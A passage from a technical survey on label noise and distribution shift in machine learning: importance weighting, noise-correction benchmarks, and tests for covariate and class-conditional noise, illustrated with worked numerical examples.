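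These experiments also compared noise correction with no correction. With a standard graph network trained on the language model's labels, Patrini and colleagues' forward correction did worse than no correction on eight of the ten data sets, and on one of them its accuracy was 30.3%, compared with 61.3% without correction. S-model, which learns the noise in an extra layer during training, gained about one point on average. Both methods assume that the noise depends only on the class, so the results are evidence against using the wrong noise model and leave open whether a good estimate of T(x) would have helped.

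### Controlled damage to the inputs

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, make the cause of label errors explicit by damaging each input in a known way, for example with blur, fog or low contrast. They then run four or five different models on the damaged input and use the prediction of one, chosen at random, as the label. For example, a handwritten 4 whose open top fills with speckles is labeled 9. They vary the type and severity of the damage on photographs, digits and census records to produce 90 versions of the data.

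For CIFAR-10, they compared these labels with those from an older benchmark, in which imperfect models label undamaged images. The networks in the table trained on the undamaged images with each set of labels. DivideMix uses the loss to separate examples whose labels are probably right from those whose labels are probably wrong, and treats the second group as unlabelled.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
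|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect models | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At low noise, the source of the errors hardly mattered. Near 50% noise, Co-teaching lost more than 20 points when the errors came from damaged images, while ordinary training lost three or four. The degree of instance dependence does not explain the gap. Islam and colleagues measure it by how far each image's label probabilities differ from the average for its class, and labels from low-contrast images scored 0.140, compared with 0.152 for labels from imperfect models.

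The direction of the errors differs between the two sets of images. Low contrast caused many other animals and objects to be labelled "cat". The share of images with that label rose by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the images labelled "cat" showed cats. A network learns so many similar mistakes as easily as the correct labels, so the mislabelled examples no longer have a high loss and selection by loss keeps them. On the tissue images, the flips were random for each image, so mislabelled examples stood out, and Co-teaching gained 15 points over ordinary training at the same noise rate.

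The figures for DivideMix are less convincing. It scored 15 points below ordinary training even at 11% noise, but it reached 95% on the combined human labels in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, so the setup may not have suited it. The labels also depend on which models vote, and a different group might have labelled the low-contrast images as something other than cats.

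## Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) the same. The name comes from statistics, where a model's inputs are called covariates. Under covariate shift, the training error can be a poor estimate of the risk even when every label is correct, because the training data contain the inputs in the wrong proportions. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied this problem in sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the population.

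For example, an app that names dog breeds might be trained on photographs taken at dog shows, while its users mostly photograph their pets at home. Photographs of poodles on sofas are rare in the training data and common in use, but the correct label for them is "poodle" in both cases.

### Label shift and concept shift

Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, flu is more common in January than in October but causes the same symptoms. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, a flat of a given size on a given street costs more today than ten years ago, so an old sales record gives the wrong price today.

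| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Weight that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | p_target(x) / p_train(x) |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | p_target(y) / p_train(y) |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | often P(X) | none without new labels |

Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's visitors have flu in October and 30% in January, and that 90% of visitors with flu and 10% of the others have a fever. In October, 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50% of feverish visitors have flu. In January, 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79% do. Giving the feverish visitors in the October data more weight would not help, because half of them would still have flu. The right weights depend on the label. They are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for visitors with flu and 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for the others.

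A clinic can find these weights without any January diagnoses. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, where label shift goes by the name target shift, describe a method called Black Box Shift Estimation. It takes any existing classifier, such as the rule that a fever means flu, and compares how often it gives each answer in the two periods. Let w₁ be the weight for flu patients and w₂ the weight for the others. Then

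0.09 w₁ + 0.09 w₂ = 0.34,

0.01 w₁ + 0.81 w₂ = 0.66.

The coefficients are the October shares of visitors with each combination of symptom and diagnosis, and the right-hand sides are the January shares with and without a fever. The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.78. The estimate becomes unreliable if the classifier's outputs hardly depend on the true class.

If every input has one correct label, a change in P(Y) cannot alter P(Y | X), so label shift is a special case of covariate shift. Concept shift is closer to label noise. The old sales records have wrong labels by today's prices, and reweighting the flats cannot correct them.

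### How correct labels can mislead

The classic example is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose that y = x² exactly and that x can be 0, 1 or 2. These values make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the training data, but 10%, 40% and 50% of the target population. With plenty of training data, least squares gives the line 1.64x − 0.18, which is nearly right at x = 0 but predicts 3.09 instead of 4 at x = 2. The best line for the target population is 2.36x − 0.91, which predicts 3.82 at x = 2. The mean squared error on the target population is 0.50 for the first line and 0.18 for the second, although the training labels contain no noise.

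Shift also arises when people choose whether to be in the sample. Suppose a company surveys its customers, half of whom are over 50, and 40% of the older customers answer but only 10% of the younger ones. Older customers then supply 80% of the answers. This is covariate shift if, within each age group, satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to answer. *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, creates covariate shift on purpose by picking a random point in feature space and sampling rows near it more often. The selection depends only on the features, so P(Y | X) does not change.

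Missing entries in a table cause the same problem. To fill in missing incomes, an analyst fits a model to people whose income is recorded and applies it to the others, who may be younger or poorer. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) treats this as a covariate shift problem for each column with gaps. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that several classical problems in statistics had this structure before machine learning researchers formalised it.

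Hospitals whose patients differ in age and background are a common textbook example of covariate shift, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) also uses them. Real hospitals may fit the covariate shift assumption poorly. Apart from the selection of sicker patients, two hospitals may use different criteria for the same diagnosis, and a new scanner may produce images unlike any in the training data.

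In the running example, suppose that the training data contain A and B in equal shares instead of 80:20. The expected training errors are

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.20 for h1,

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10 for h2.

The clean risks on the target population are still 0.11 and 0.13, so with a large sample ERM picks the wrong classifier. It would pick h1 if A made up more than 75% of the training data. Held-out examples would not reveal the mistake, since they come from the same 50:50 mix.

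### Importance weighting

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by its weight w(x). The proof that this removes the bias takes two lines. For any fixed classifier h and loss ℓ,

E_train[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)] = Σ p_train(x) P(y | x) × [p_target(x)/p_train(x)] × ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p_target(x) P(y | x) ℓ(h(x), y) = E_target[ℓ(h(X), Y)],

where the sums run over all x and y. The last step relies on P(y | x) being the same in both distributions.

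A and B each make up half of the training data in the running example, so their weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted training error averages 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.11 for h1 and, similarly, 0.13 for h2. In the customer survey, each person's weight is the overall response rate divided by their age group's response rate, or 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 for older customers and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for younger ones.

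The same weights correct cross-validation, which estimates a model's error by repeatedly holding out some of the training data. Kimura and Hino give a proof that the weighted version is almost unbiased under covariate shift. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which error estimates from weighted training were consistently too low, probably because the theorem covers a fixed classifier, while a trained one has adapted to the few examples with large weights.

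### What the weights cost

A weighted average depends more heavily on some examples than on others, so it varies more from sample to sample. If the loss has about the same variance everywhere, weighting multiplies the variance of the average by about E_train[w²]. With weights of 1.6 and 0.4 this is

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36,

so n weighted examples are worth about n/1.36 examples from the target distribution, or 7,350 for a sample of 10,000. The cost for a particular comparison can differ. Here h1 and h2 disagree on 20% of A and 40% of B, and B has the small weight, so weighted ERM needs only 1.2 times as many examples as ERM on data from the target population to be equally reliable. With 10,000 examples it picks h2 about 0.01% of the time.

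The cost rises quickly as A becomes rarer in the training data.

| Share of A in training | Training risk of h1 | Training risk of h2 | Weights for A and B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.110 | 0.130 | 1 and 1 | n |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.6 and 0.4 | n/1.36 |
| 10% | 0.320 | 0.060 | 8 and 0.22 | n/6.4 |
| 1% | 0.347 | 0.051 | 80 and 0.20 | n/64 |
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.050 | undefined and 0.20 | no correction possible |

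The last row shows why weighting needs training data wherever the target population has any. Without examples from A, the weighted average covers only B's contribution to the risk, which is 0.07 for h1 and 0.01 for h2, and we cannot learn how either classifier does on A from more B data. Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, call this requirement positivity and advise analysts to consider restricting predictions to regions where the two populations overlap enough.

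With continuous inputs, the weights can be unbounded even when the populations overlap everywhere. If a feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both populations, with mean 0 in training and mean m in the target, then E_train[w²] = e^(m²), which is about 2.7 for m = 1, 55 for m = 2 and 8,100 for m = 3. These factors multiply across independent features, so E_train[w²] can become very large when there are many inputs.

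Some of that variance is avoidable, because the weights also correct for shifts in features that don't affect the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights on a representation of the input that keeps the information about the label. Suppose the label depends on only one of two features, and that feature shifts by one standard deviation while the other shifts by two. Weights based on both features multiply the variance by e⁵, or 148, while weights based on the relevant feature multiply it by 2.7. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, weighting on the representation gives a lower expected target risk than weighting on the full input once the sample is large enough. The proof takes the representation as given, but in practice it has to be learned.

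An older remedy that takes less computation is to soften the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1, which leaves some of the bias. The table shows this for the straight line, where the full weights are 0.2, 1 and 5.

| Power λ | Fitted line with unlimited data | Target error of that line | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.64x − 0.18 | 0.50 | n |
| 0.5 | 2.00x − 0.47 | 0.25 | n/1.4 |
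| 1 (full weighting) | 2.36x − 0.91 | 0.18 | n/2.9 |

The method in the middle row removes four fifths of the avoidable error with a much smaller drawback. Another method replaces the weight with p_target/[(1 − λ) p_train + λ p_target], which never exceeds 1/λ.

The best λ depends on the sample size, the label noise and how well the model fits, and the analyst usually knows little about the fit. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a linear model for each of several values of λ and average the predictions, with shares that depend on the data. If the model is misspecified, the average does as well as the best mixture of these fits as the sample grows. If the model is correct, nearly all of the share goes to the unweighted fit. In their simulations, the method often beat rules that pick one λ.

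### Estimating the weights

In practice the weights are unknown, and analysts estimate them from the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled target inputs. Dividing one estimated density by another magnifies the errors in both. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier assigns input x probability s(x) of coming from the training sample, then w(x) is proportional to (1 − s(x))/s(x), by Bayes's rule. In the running example with equally large samples, an input from A comes from the training sample with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 5/13, so the ratio is (8/13)/(5/13) = 1.6, which equals the true weight.

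Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, argue that recovering the whole ratio is unnecessary. Their method keeps the training weights as close to equal as possible while making certain weighted averages match those of the target inputs. In the running example, matching the share of A is enough to produce the exact weights, 1.6 and 0.4. The choice of averages matters. If the training inputs are −1 and +1 and the target inputs are −2 and +2, in equal shares, both means are zero, so matching the mean leaves the weights equal even though the two populations have no input in common. In their experiments, they divide each feature into ten ranges and match the share of examples in each.

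Errors in the weights carry over to the model. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that estimated weights converge more slowly than the usual 1/√n, and that this slows the estimation of the model's parameters too. Their remedy adds a second estimate, f̂(x), which predicts the label from the input with a flexible method. To train a simpler model g, they minimise the sum of two averages:

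the training average of ŵ(x) [(y − g(x))² − (f̂(x) − g(x))²],

the target average of (f̂(x) − g(x))².

If the weights ŵ are right, the two terms with f̂ cancel on average, leaving the ordinary weighted risk. If f̂ is right, the training average does not depend on g, and the target average measures how far g is from the truth on the target population. The procedure therefore converges to the right answer if either estimate does.

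### When weighting is needed

Shimodaira showed that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y | X). If the model is correct, equal weights are best. For moderate-sized samples, the best weights lie between the two, and Shimodaira proposed choosing them by a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

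Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that a correct model does not need weights. At any input x, the true parameter value has the lowest average log loss, −log p(y | x), because the average for any other value is higher by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true value is therefore also best for every mixture of inputs. In the example of the curve, an analyst who fits a quadratic instead of a line recovers y = x² from either population.

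The weights then only add variance. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary maximum likelihood, using no target data at all, has an excess risk on the target population of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where I_S and I_T measure how much one example from the training and the target distribution reveals about the parameters (the Fisher information). They also prove that no other method can beat this by more than a constant factor. For a straight line with normally distributed inputs whose mean shifts by three standard deviations, the trace is 11, compared with 2 when there is no shift. The shift thus makes the error 5.5 times as large. Importance weighting on the same data would reduce the effective sample size by a factor of about 8,100.

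Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice, and the weighted version is optimal in certain worst cases, provided the weights have an upper limit.

The same distinction applies to rich and restricted classes of classifiers. In a rich class, the same classifier is best for both the training and target distributions, as long as the training data cover the target population. In a restricted class, the choice between h1 and h2 depends on the proportions of A and B.

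### Flexible models

The flexibility of modern models does not by itself guarantee that they are on the safe side of this division, as Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They point out that most studies in which flexible models did well without weights assumed that the model class contains the true function. This assumption can fail, for instance if the class consists of smooth functions and the true function has a jump.

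They analyse kernel ridge regression, which fits a combination of simple functions, each centred on a training input, and penalises complicated fits. Depending on the choice of simple functions, the method covers models from a straight line to very flexible curves. As the sample grows, the fit converges to the function in the class that is closest to the truth, measured on the training distribution with equal weights and on the target distribution with importance weights. In the curve example, these two functions are the straight lines with errors of 0.50 and 0.18. In a more flexible class, the two functions are closer to each other and to the truth, so a shift does less damage. This fits the observation that very large models are fairly robust to covariate shift.

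*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) extends the theory to a wider family of methods that includes gradient descent with early stopping. When the weights are bounded and the class contains the true function, these methods learn as fast as any method can. When the weights are unbounded, truncating the largest ones makes learning nearly as fast. The paper also gives learning rates for functions outside the class. Its theorem requires stronger regularization the more often very large weights occur.

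Amoukou and colleagues ran the largest recent test. They took three tabular data sets, on income, credit and health, and split each one by the values of a single feature, for example into younger and older people. Nine tenths of one part became the target population, and the rest of the data became the source. Repeating this for every feature gave 292 covariate shifts. They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on part of the source data and then continued training on a second part with different weights. The table gives the average relative improvement over the original model on the target population. Its columns group the shifts by how much the original model's average error differed between target and source.

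| Data and weights for the continued training | Target error lower by up to 0.075 | Target error higher by up to 0.106 | Target error higher by 0.106 to 0.211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, equal weights | 12.1% | 9.3% | 24.2% |
| Source data, weights from a classifier | 12.1% | 8.5% | 24.7% |
| Source data, weights from matched averages | 11.9% | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| Labelled target data, equal weights | 11.0% | 11.9% | 26.6% |

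Weighting made little difference, and even labelled target data helped only slightly more than extra source data. When Amoukou and colleagues repeated the study with a misspecified linear model, continued training with equal weights barely improved the model on the harmful shifts, or made it worse, while every weighting method improved it substantially. Shimodaira's theory predicts both results.

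Other shifts were harder. When they changed the share of positive labels as well as the features, weights from matched averages improved the model by 17.7% on the mildest group of shifts, while labelled target data improved it by 37.3%. On census data from different American states and years, for shifts that raised the error by 0.14 to 0.24, the improvement was 13.9% with matched averages, 12.9% with equal weights and 27.4% with labelled target data. One likely explanation is that people with the same recorded characteristics earn different amounts in different states and years. This is concept shift, which no weighting of inputs can correct.

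In a study of Belgian schools, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues used the scores of students in Flanders on a financial literacy test to predict the scores of students in Wallonia, who had not taken it. Their model, a sum of many small regression trees, gave nearly the same predictions with and without weights, and they concluded that covariate shift may not be a severe problem there. The evidence is limited because there are no Walloon scores to check the predictions against. The two fits would also agree if the relation between background and scores differed between the regions, because neither fit can detect such a difference.

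### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Experiments with neural networks cast doubt on weighting for a different reason. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had nearly disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point, though the first figure is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases,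 although with extreme weights the effect took over 100 passes through the data to fade, instead of the usual three or four.

Their weights depended on the class, so the experiments concerned label shift. The explanation applies to weights of any kind, however. For an example with a high score z, the logistic loss is about e^(−z), and a weight w changes it to

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's score by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters while scores are around 5, but if the network can fit every training label, training raises the scores without limit, and 5.5 is negligible when they reach 500. Soudry and colleagues had already shown that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent in this case approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. Weighting an example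 by 3 is like including it three times, and copies of a point do not move that boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved theorems that formalize this reasoning. On data that a linear classifier can separate, the weights change how fast training approaches the widest-margin boundary, but not which boundary it approaches. The gap shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. The weights can therefore still matter when training stops early. On data that the classifier cannot separate, the weights affect where the boundary ends up.

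Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading effect of importance weights to the loss function. At high scores z, they replaced the logistic loss with one that falls like 1/z. A weight of 256 then gives 256/z = 1/(z/256), the same as dividing the score by 256, and the effect does not fade as scores grow. They considered a linear classifier in very high dimensions, trained on τ times as many positives as negatives and tested on equal numbers. They proved that its test error goes to zero with enough data if the negatives are weighted by about τ³, rather than the standard importance weight of τ. The widest-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting. In experiments on images, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

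Byrd and Lipton also noted that a network able to represent the true labels may not need weights, as in Shimodaira's case of a correct model. They tried to rule this out by flipping 5% of the training labels so that the classes overlapped. The weights still had little effect, because the network fitted the wrong labels too. Weighting has little effect on a network that memorises its training data, whether or not its predictions are right elsewhere.

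They found two practical ways to change the outcome with an ordinary loss. The first is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters that stops the scores from growing without limit. It restored part of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up project, reproduced this difference between L2 regularisation and dropout only when the two classes were equally common in training. The second way is to discard examples instead of weighting them, which did change the networks' predictions. With equal shares of A and B, discarding three quarters of the B examples restores the 80:20 mix and leaves 6,250 of every 10,000 examples, somewhat fewer than the effective sample size of 7,350 that weighting would give.

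## Telling the models apart from data

If 70% of the observed labels at some input are +1, the input may be ambiguous, with every label correct, or it may always belong to class +1, with 30% of its labels flipped. Or the labels may be correct for the place and time they come from, while the target population follows a different rule (concept shift). ERM over a rich class predicts +1 in all three cases. On the target population, that prediction is wrong 30% of the time in the first case and never in the second, while in the third its error could be anything from 0 to 100%. More examples from the same source would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not distinguish the three cases.

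Label noise and concept shift are hard to separate even in theory. Iacovissi and colleagues list both as changes in P(Y | X), and Zhu and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, treat a noisy training set as a sample from another population with the same inputs but a different rule for the labels. Any concept shift from a rule η to a rule η̃ can also be described as label noise, because a process that ignores the correct label at x and draws a new one from η̃(x) counts as label noise.

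Assuming class-conditional noise rules out some models but still leaves more than one that fits the data. The assumption is that the observed label is independent of the input once the true label is known. *L_DMI* (2019), which proposes a loss function for such noise, notes that no algorithm can tell the true label from another label that meets the same condition. The observed label itself meets it, so a model with no noise always fits the data. The paper therefore assumes that the true label is the candidate with the most information about the input. This attributes randomness in the observed labels to labelling errors rather than ambiguous inputs wherever both explanations fit, which is reasonable for photographs of animals but much less so for medical diagnoses.

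### Further data that can decide

Asking several people to label the same example can separate flips from ambiguity if they know more than the model. Suppose the model sees only an X-ray, while the annotators can also look up the biopsy, and 70% of the labels for patients with a given X-ray are "tumour". If the X-ray is ambiguous and the annotators make no mistakes, three annotators agree about every patient. If all these patients have tumours and each annotator independently errs 30% of the time, the three agree only 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time. Annotators who see only the X-ray have to guess when it is ambiguous, so their disagreements look just like flips.

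Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected repeated labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three paid workers labelled each image, and they were wrong about 17.7% of the time on average. At least one of the three was wrong on 40.2% of the images, so all three were right on 59.8%. If every image had the same 17.7% error rate and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right on only 0.823³ ≈ 56%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain images or classes. The workers were unanimous on 60.3% of the images, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 0.5%. Repeated annotation cannot reveal such shared mistakes, but they were rare in this dataset.

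However, a worker who disagrees with the official label can still be right. Some CIFAR-100 images labeled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers were more likely to choose "man". That counts as an error, although both are in the picture.

Repeated labels also make it possible to estimate a transition matrix for each annotator, a method that goes back to Dawid and Skene, but labelling everything several times is expensive. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) proposes a cheaper substitute that needs only one label per example and a record of who gave it. The method trains one model on each annotator's labels, uses it to predict how that annotator would have labelled everybody else's examples, and combines the predictions as votes. This assumes that all annotators received the same mix of examples. If the careless team also had the hardest archive, both its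 labelling errors and its harder examples would make its models differ from the others.

A small clean sample gives more direct evidence. If experts check 100 training examples of the 70% kind and find that all are positive, the cause is flips. If they confirm every observed label, the cause is ambiguity. The flip rate estimated from 100 examples has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Experts who check the training data by the training population's standard cannot detect concept shift, because that requires labelled examples from the target population.

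Anchor points (inputs that certainly belong to one class) give the flip rates without new labels, but only if the rates are the same throughout the class. Unlabelled target inputs show whether P(X) has changed, but they do not help with the 70% question, because ambiguity, flips and concept shift can all occur with the same inputs.

### How one model turns into another

Even when the original cause is known, processing the data can replace it with a different one. Suppose that 25% of the labels in cluster A are wrong and those in B are all right. After a perfect filter removes every mislabelled example, the remaining examples from A make up 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the original data, and those from B make up 0.20. The remaining labels are all correct, but A's share of the data is now 75% instead of 80%, which is covariate shift. Both h1 and h2 then have an expected training error of 0.125. With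 any more noise in A, ERM picks h2 even after perfect filtering.

Without the filter, h2 scores better once the noise in A exceeds 12.5%, so cleaning reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. A mistake on an example with flip rate ρ has weight 1 − 2ρ in the noisy data and 1 − ρ after perfect cleaning. Weighting the examples that remain after cleaning by 1/(1 − ρ) removes the rest of the bias.

That repair is not always available. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* that under class-conditional noise, the examples of each class that survive the filter have the same distribution of inputs as before, so the filter changes only the class proportions. With ρ₋ = 0.4 and ρ₊ = 0, for example, positives rise from 50% to 62.5% of the data. This is label shift, and two class weights correct it. If the noise depends on the input, however, the filter can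 remove some kinds of input altogether. When annotators mislabel every example near the boundary between two classes, no clean example from that region is left to weight.

A transition matrix can never prove that label noise is class-conditional, because all instance-dependent noise also gives such a matrix when averaged over each class. Suppose that half of the deer photographs in a data set are blurred, and that annotators label 40% of the blurred ones "horse" but label all the sharp ones correctly. The matrix for the whole data set shows that 20% of deer are labeled "horse", exactly as if every deer photograph had a 20% chance of that error.

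Covariate shift can also pass for concept shift if the variable that moved is missing from the data. Take two groups of patients with identical records, and suppose that 10% of the first group and 90% of the second have a disease. If the groups are equally large in the training data, the records give

P(Y = +1) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50.

If the second group makes up 80% of the target population, the rate there is

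P(Y = +1) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Nothing has changed within either group. If the records included the group, this would be covariate shift with weights of 0.4 and 1.6. Without the group in the records, the same input has a different label distribution in the two populations, which is concept shift.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that in practice hidden variables usually influence both the inputs and the label. A hidden variable that influences only the inputs produces covariate shift, and one that influences the label, which in turn determines the inputs, produces label shift. When a variable that influences both shifts, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together, and the one relation that stays fixed, P(X, Y | hidden variable), can't be observed in the data.

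Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial example in which the outcome rises with the input inside every environment (each hospital, say), but the average of a hidden variable differs between environments. A linear regression on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls with the input, which is Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to find relations that hold in all environments behaved similarly. Giving the regression summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of its inputs, corrected the direction of the relation, and adding a recorded variable related to the hidden one improved the predictions further. They suggest that extra columns can stand in for unrecorded variables, which could explain why Nastl and Hardt had earlier found, across 16 tabular data sets, that models using every available column did better in new populations than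 models using only plausible causes of the outcome.

### Tests of class-conditional noise

In 2020, when most methods for noisy labels assumed class-conditional noise, Chen and colleagues devised a test of the assumption. If each label flips with a 20% chance whatever the input, nobody can predict which labels will flip, so no classifier can have an error below 20% on fresh noisy labels. In general, the prediction and the observed label are independent within true class i under class-conditional noise, so they agree at most as often as the most common observed label occurs in that class. The error against noisy labels is therefore at least

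1 − Σ_i w_i max_j T_ij,

where w_i is the share of class i and T_ij is the chance that class i has the label j.

They applied the test to Clothing1M, using a transition matrix estimated from images whose labels had been refined. The formula gives a minimum error of 38.2%, but a network trained on half of the images had an error of 16.1% on the noisy labels of the other half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a gap this large under class-conditional noise is below 10^(−21,250). This bound assumes the matrix is exact, but only a very large estimation error could explain a gap of 22 points.

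The gap also gives a rough measure of how often a wrong label is the most common one for an image. If the correct label were the most common one on every image, no classifier could agree with the noisy labels more often than the correct labels do, which is about 61.5% of the time according to *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020). The network agreed with the noisy labels 84% of the time. If each image has one correct label, a wrong label must therefore be the most common one on at least 22% of the images, where the relative signal strength is zero. Methods that assume class-conditional noise cannot correct for the noise on those images, which fits the small gain from Patrini and colleagues' loss correction on this data set.

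The test misses milder forms of instance dependence. For the blurred deer, the best guess is still "deer" for every photograph, and the error of 20% equals the minimum under class-conditional noise.

Wei and colleagues could examine the label noise in CIFAR-10 more closely because the dataset also has clean labels. They divided the images of each true class into five clusters, using features from a network trained on the clean labels, and computed how often each cluster received each wrong label. They also generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix but no dependence on the image. The error patterns of the human labels differed between clusters, but those of the artificial labels were nearly the same in all five. A t-test on the distances between the patterns gave p = 1.8 × 10^(−36). This p-value probably overstates the evidence, since the ten repetitions behind it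 reuse the same human labels.

The effects on training are easier to interpret. The table gives test accuracy with artificial labels minus test accuracy with human labels, in percentage points, so a positive number means that human errors did more harm. "Worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one.

| Human labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Forward correction | DivideMix |
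|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100N, 100 classes | 40.2% | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

A single transition matrix therefore leaves out something that lowers the accuracy of ordinary training by 4 to 9 points on CIFAR-10. It leaves out very little on CIFAR-100, possibly because the 100 classes are narrow enough that an image's class already contains much of what makes the image confusing. The omission has little effect on DivideMix on either data set.

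### Tests of a shift in the inputs

Testing for covariate shift looks easier, because it needs only two sets of unlabeled inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this with images. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets by adding pixel noise, rotating or shifting images, making adversarial changes, or removing examples of one class. The altered share was 10%, 50% or 100%. Each method had to detect the change at the 5% significance level.

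Comparing raw pixels worked poorly with small samples. The best method ran an existing classifier on both samples and compared the predicted probabilities for each class using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With ten classes, it reported a shift if any p-value fell below 0.05/10. The table shows the share of shifts detected by this method and by a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart.

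| Target images available | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Existing classifier, small shifts only | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Existing classifier, large shifts only | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These tests can detect a shift without identifying its type. For example, they give the same warning for a rotation as for the removal of examples of one class, which is label shift. They can also miss a shift. In the example of the two hidden groups, the records look the same in both populations, so the tests detect no shift even though the disease rate rises from 50% to 74%.

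A detected shift can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between MNIST's training and test images, where the sixes in the training data lean slightly further to the right, but the difference did not hurt accuracy. With enough data, even a trivial change becomes significant. If the share of cluster A falls from 80% to 79.8%, a comparison of a million inputs from each population will usually detect the change, but the risk of h1 rises only from 0.1100 to 0.1106.

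Judging the harm from a shift probably requires some labels, since *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems on the impossibility of predicting how far a model's performance will degrade. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that most clearly belong to the new population and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this took labels for 0.1% to 1% of the target examples.

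### Covariate or concept shift in tabular data

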